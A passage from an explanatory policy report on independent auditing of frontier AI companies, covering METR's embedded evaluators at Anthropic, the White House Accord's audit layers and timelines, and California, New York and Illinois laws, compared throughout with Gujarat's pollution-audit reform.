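| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers; short-notice inspections of its buildings | Entirely new ways to cheat |

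At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks whether staff followed the release procedure. This can reveal that a company has published only its most flattering results. At level 3, auditors may no longer take payment from the company they audit, a rule similar to the Gujarat reform. Level 4 is for cases where the auditor must assume the company is trying hard to cheat. The researchers think audits at this level might eventually help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

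An audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2, while levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. These estimates carry "very high uncertainty". A large developer can afford an audit at any level, but would find it harder to spare the staff time and reveal its secrets.

In January 2026 the researchers considered level 1 achievable immediately and recommended it as the minimum for frontier developers. They counted METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits of this kind. They recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but thought level 3 would be possible in early 2027 at best. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could do the auditing, so they may overrate the need for it. But even a sceptic can use the levels to ask what an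 evaluator saw.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools similar to its own risk staff's, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

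METR may publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic can require METR to black out passages only if they fall into narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks the cuts go too far, it can object in public without revealing what was removed.

Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers at Anthropic, with only METR in the top one so far. The terms compare with Apollo Research's at OpenAI as follows:

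| Evaluator | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Anthropic can black out narrow categories but has no veto |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More than the lowest tier gets | The evaluator can publish without approval |
| Anthropic's lowest tier, which includes SecureBio | Enough for a narrow review | The evaluator needs Anthropic's permission |
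| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Narrow, according to one critic | OpenAI can ask for cuts to protect confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

At Anthropic, the outside evaluators with the least access also have the least freedom to publish. Some of SecureBio's findings could help someone make a biological weapon, so Anthropic has good reason to check the details. But a company that can block a whole report can also suppress a harmless summary that makes it look bad. Letting Anthropic withhold only fixed categories of information, as in METR's agreement, would keep the dangerous details private without giving it that power.

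The limits on Apollo's use of conversations with OpenAI's employees could matter more than the cuts. If an employee mentions over lunch that a test was rushed, and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may have to find a document that shows it. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but people who see a problem often tell someone before they write it down.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Both companies choose their own evaluators. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's say over who reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports is the closest arrangement to Gujarat's assigned auditors. The trustees have less reason than the company to prefer a lenient reviewer, but Anthropic proposes the candidates, and the Trust doesn't have to use this power.

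Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR said in earlier years that it took no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepted free model access and compute credits. Under those terms, a developer can still withdraw access if an evaluator publishes unfavorable findings, even though there is no fee to withhold.

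Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to reconcile with this standard. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's share alone would average $200 million a year, about 20 times the budget of the US government's testing centre. The announcement describes this as building capacity, so it isn't necessarily a payment to Accenture. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, and it could lose business if a report frightened its clients away from AI. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see.

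Evaluators may also want a job at a developer later, which would give them a reason to soften their findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between the industry and auditing, in either direction. Such moves are common in a field this small. For instance, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, notes that one member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. That doesn't mean that either person softened the report.

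### What embedding adds

Embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the people who make them. METR's access at Anthropic therefore seems closest to level 2, and might go further if the team stays for years. It falls short of level 3 because Anthropic normally withholds the architecture of its models. If Sydney Von Arx is right that only two of the four organisations embedded at OpenAI can talk freely to employees, the other two lack the interviews that level 2 requires, regardless of their technical access.

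Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions from the security industry. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", since large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents and to leave some areas unreviewed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the announcement the best news he had seen all week and hoped other developers would copy it. Both could be right, because six people can find important problems even if they can't vouch for the areas they don't review.

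Another difference from banking is that a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while AI companies can limit their evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations, as the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out. Hiring more evaluators wouldn't change this. METR has some protection because a company that expelled it would attract bad publicity, but it would be easier for the company to let the agreement run out or to answer questions a little more slowly each month.

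Embedding might also make evaluators more sympathetic to the company. The psychologist Max Bazerman and others, cited by Duflo and colleagues, argued that auditors can't psychologically remain impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can counteract such ties. But Gujarat's auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, whereas embedded evaluators may work alongside the same colleagues every day.

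METR can examine Anthropic's models and publish its findings, but its reported terms don't let it stop a launch. A bad finding will delay a model only if Anthropic's leaders decide to wait, perhaps because they would rather fix the problem than have METR publicize it. They have more reason to wait if METR can publish before the launch than if its report comes out a month later.

### Why companies limit access

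Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing, is commercially sensitive. METR's team sees much of this material, but not customer data or privileged exchanges with lawyers, and normally not model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic is worried about leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies.

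That worry is reasonable, because METR also has staff embedded at OpenAI, and a researcher who had seen both companies' designs could accidentally reveal something valuable. METR therefore keeps its Anthropic team separate, and even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. But colleagues who can't see the evidence can't catch the team's mistakes or notice that two developers have the same problem.

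A company's need for secrecy is a stronger reason to control evaluators' access to sensitive information than to refuse it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show such information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Anthropic seems to accept part of this, since it says it will generally try to share architecture details after an internal review when the stakes justify it. But Anthropic decides when the stakes are high enough, and an evaluator may not know enough about an undisclosed detail to argue for seeing it.

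Developers also worry that outside evaluations will slow them down, because evaluators take up staff time, often in the busiest weeks before a launch, and deeper audits take up more. Embedding evaluators in the company could reduce this problem, because evaluators who already know the company don't need to start over with each model.

Companies also need a chance to correct factual errors before publication. An evaluator who misreads an internal log could accuse a developer of something it didn't do. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have this chance without gaining influence over the conclusions. That probably means the evaluator should record the company's comments and decide alone whether to accept them.

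### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page agreement with four layers of controls and audits. The companies agreed to monitor their models, empower an internal team to check whether the monitoring works, work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all.

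The external auditor's job is to assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This is a narrower task than judging whether the model is safe. If a company intends its filters to stop only the crudest requests for help with a cyberattack, an auditor could truthfully report that they work as intended.

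The companies are supposed to agree on shared standards at regular meetings, but Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. It doesn't set a level of assurance either, so it might be satisfied by a three-week test of one model or by a team of evaluators who work inside the company for years.

On 3 December, administration officials met the companies to discuss dates. CNA, quoting a White House statement, reports these deadlines:

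| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The auditors should thus arrive up to a month before the minimum standards do. They could spend that time learning how the company works or helping to write the standards. If they helped, they would know exactly what the standards were meant to achieve, but they would later have to judge controls they had partly designed.

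The companies hire the auditors, so they presumably choose and pay them, as Gujarat's plants did. The auditors report to the board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. This arrangement at least gives directors a source of information besides the chief executive, which OpenAI's former directors say they lacked. None of the four layers involves publishing the audit, so the public may learn only that an audit took place.

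Whether a bad finding can delay a release depends on each company's rules. The Accord makes the committee responsible for ensuring that the company fixes any problems, but doesn't expressly give it the power to stop a launch. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has that power, so if it receives the auditor's reports, it could stop a launch because of a bad finding. At a company whose committee can only advise, the chief executive might release the model anyway.

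Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance. The dates announced in December make it easier for outsiders to notice a missed deadline, as long as the companies disclose whom they have hired.

### California, New York and Illinois

State laws are binding, but so far they mostly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. It doesn't require them to hire outside evaluators, and developers that do can choose the evaluator and agree on the terms.

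*Trust but Verify* is named after the reasoning behind this law. The companies have most of the expertise, so California trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies try to verify the companies' claims. It favours this approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators write stricter rules, but it also says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. This matters because a regulator that can't test a claim has to rely on the company that made it.

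New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, according to a summary of an article by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. Illinois thus goes further than California on outside checks, because developers can't opt out of the audits. But like audits under the Accord, compliance audits can only show that a company kept its promises, which offers little reassurance if those promises were weak.

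An annual audit is also unlikely to affect a particular launch. A developer working at the pace of OpenAI's summer launches could release six models between audits. The audit would be more useful for finding habits that persist across launches, such as late reports or skipped reviews. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining regular audits of slow-changing matters like these with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

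If developers choose and pay their auditors in Illinois, auditors could gain business by being lenient, as in Gujarat. State officials could reduce this problem by adopting part of the Indian reform. For example, they could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one at random from those without a conflict of interest, and have a second auditor repeat part of the work. But the experiment tested all its changes together, so nobody knows how well a partial version would work.

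Several bipartisan proposals in Congress would require independent audits or tests before release, Tam notes. Amodei made a similar proposal in June 2026. According to The Decoder article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified third parties to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

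Under such a law, a bad finding could stop a release even if the developer's leaders disagreed. But the developer would have much more to gain from a lenient tester, just as Gujarat's plants had reason to want a reading below the legal limit. Gujarat's auditors were qualified third parties too, so the law would also have to specify who assigns the testers, who pays them and who checks their work.
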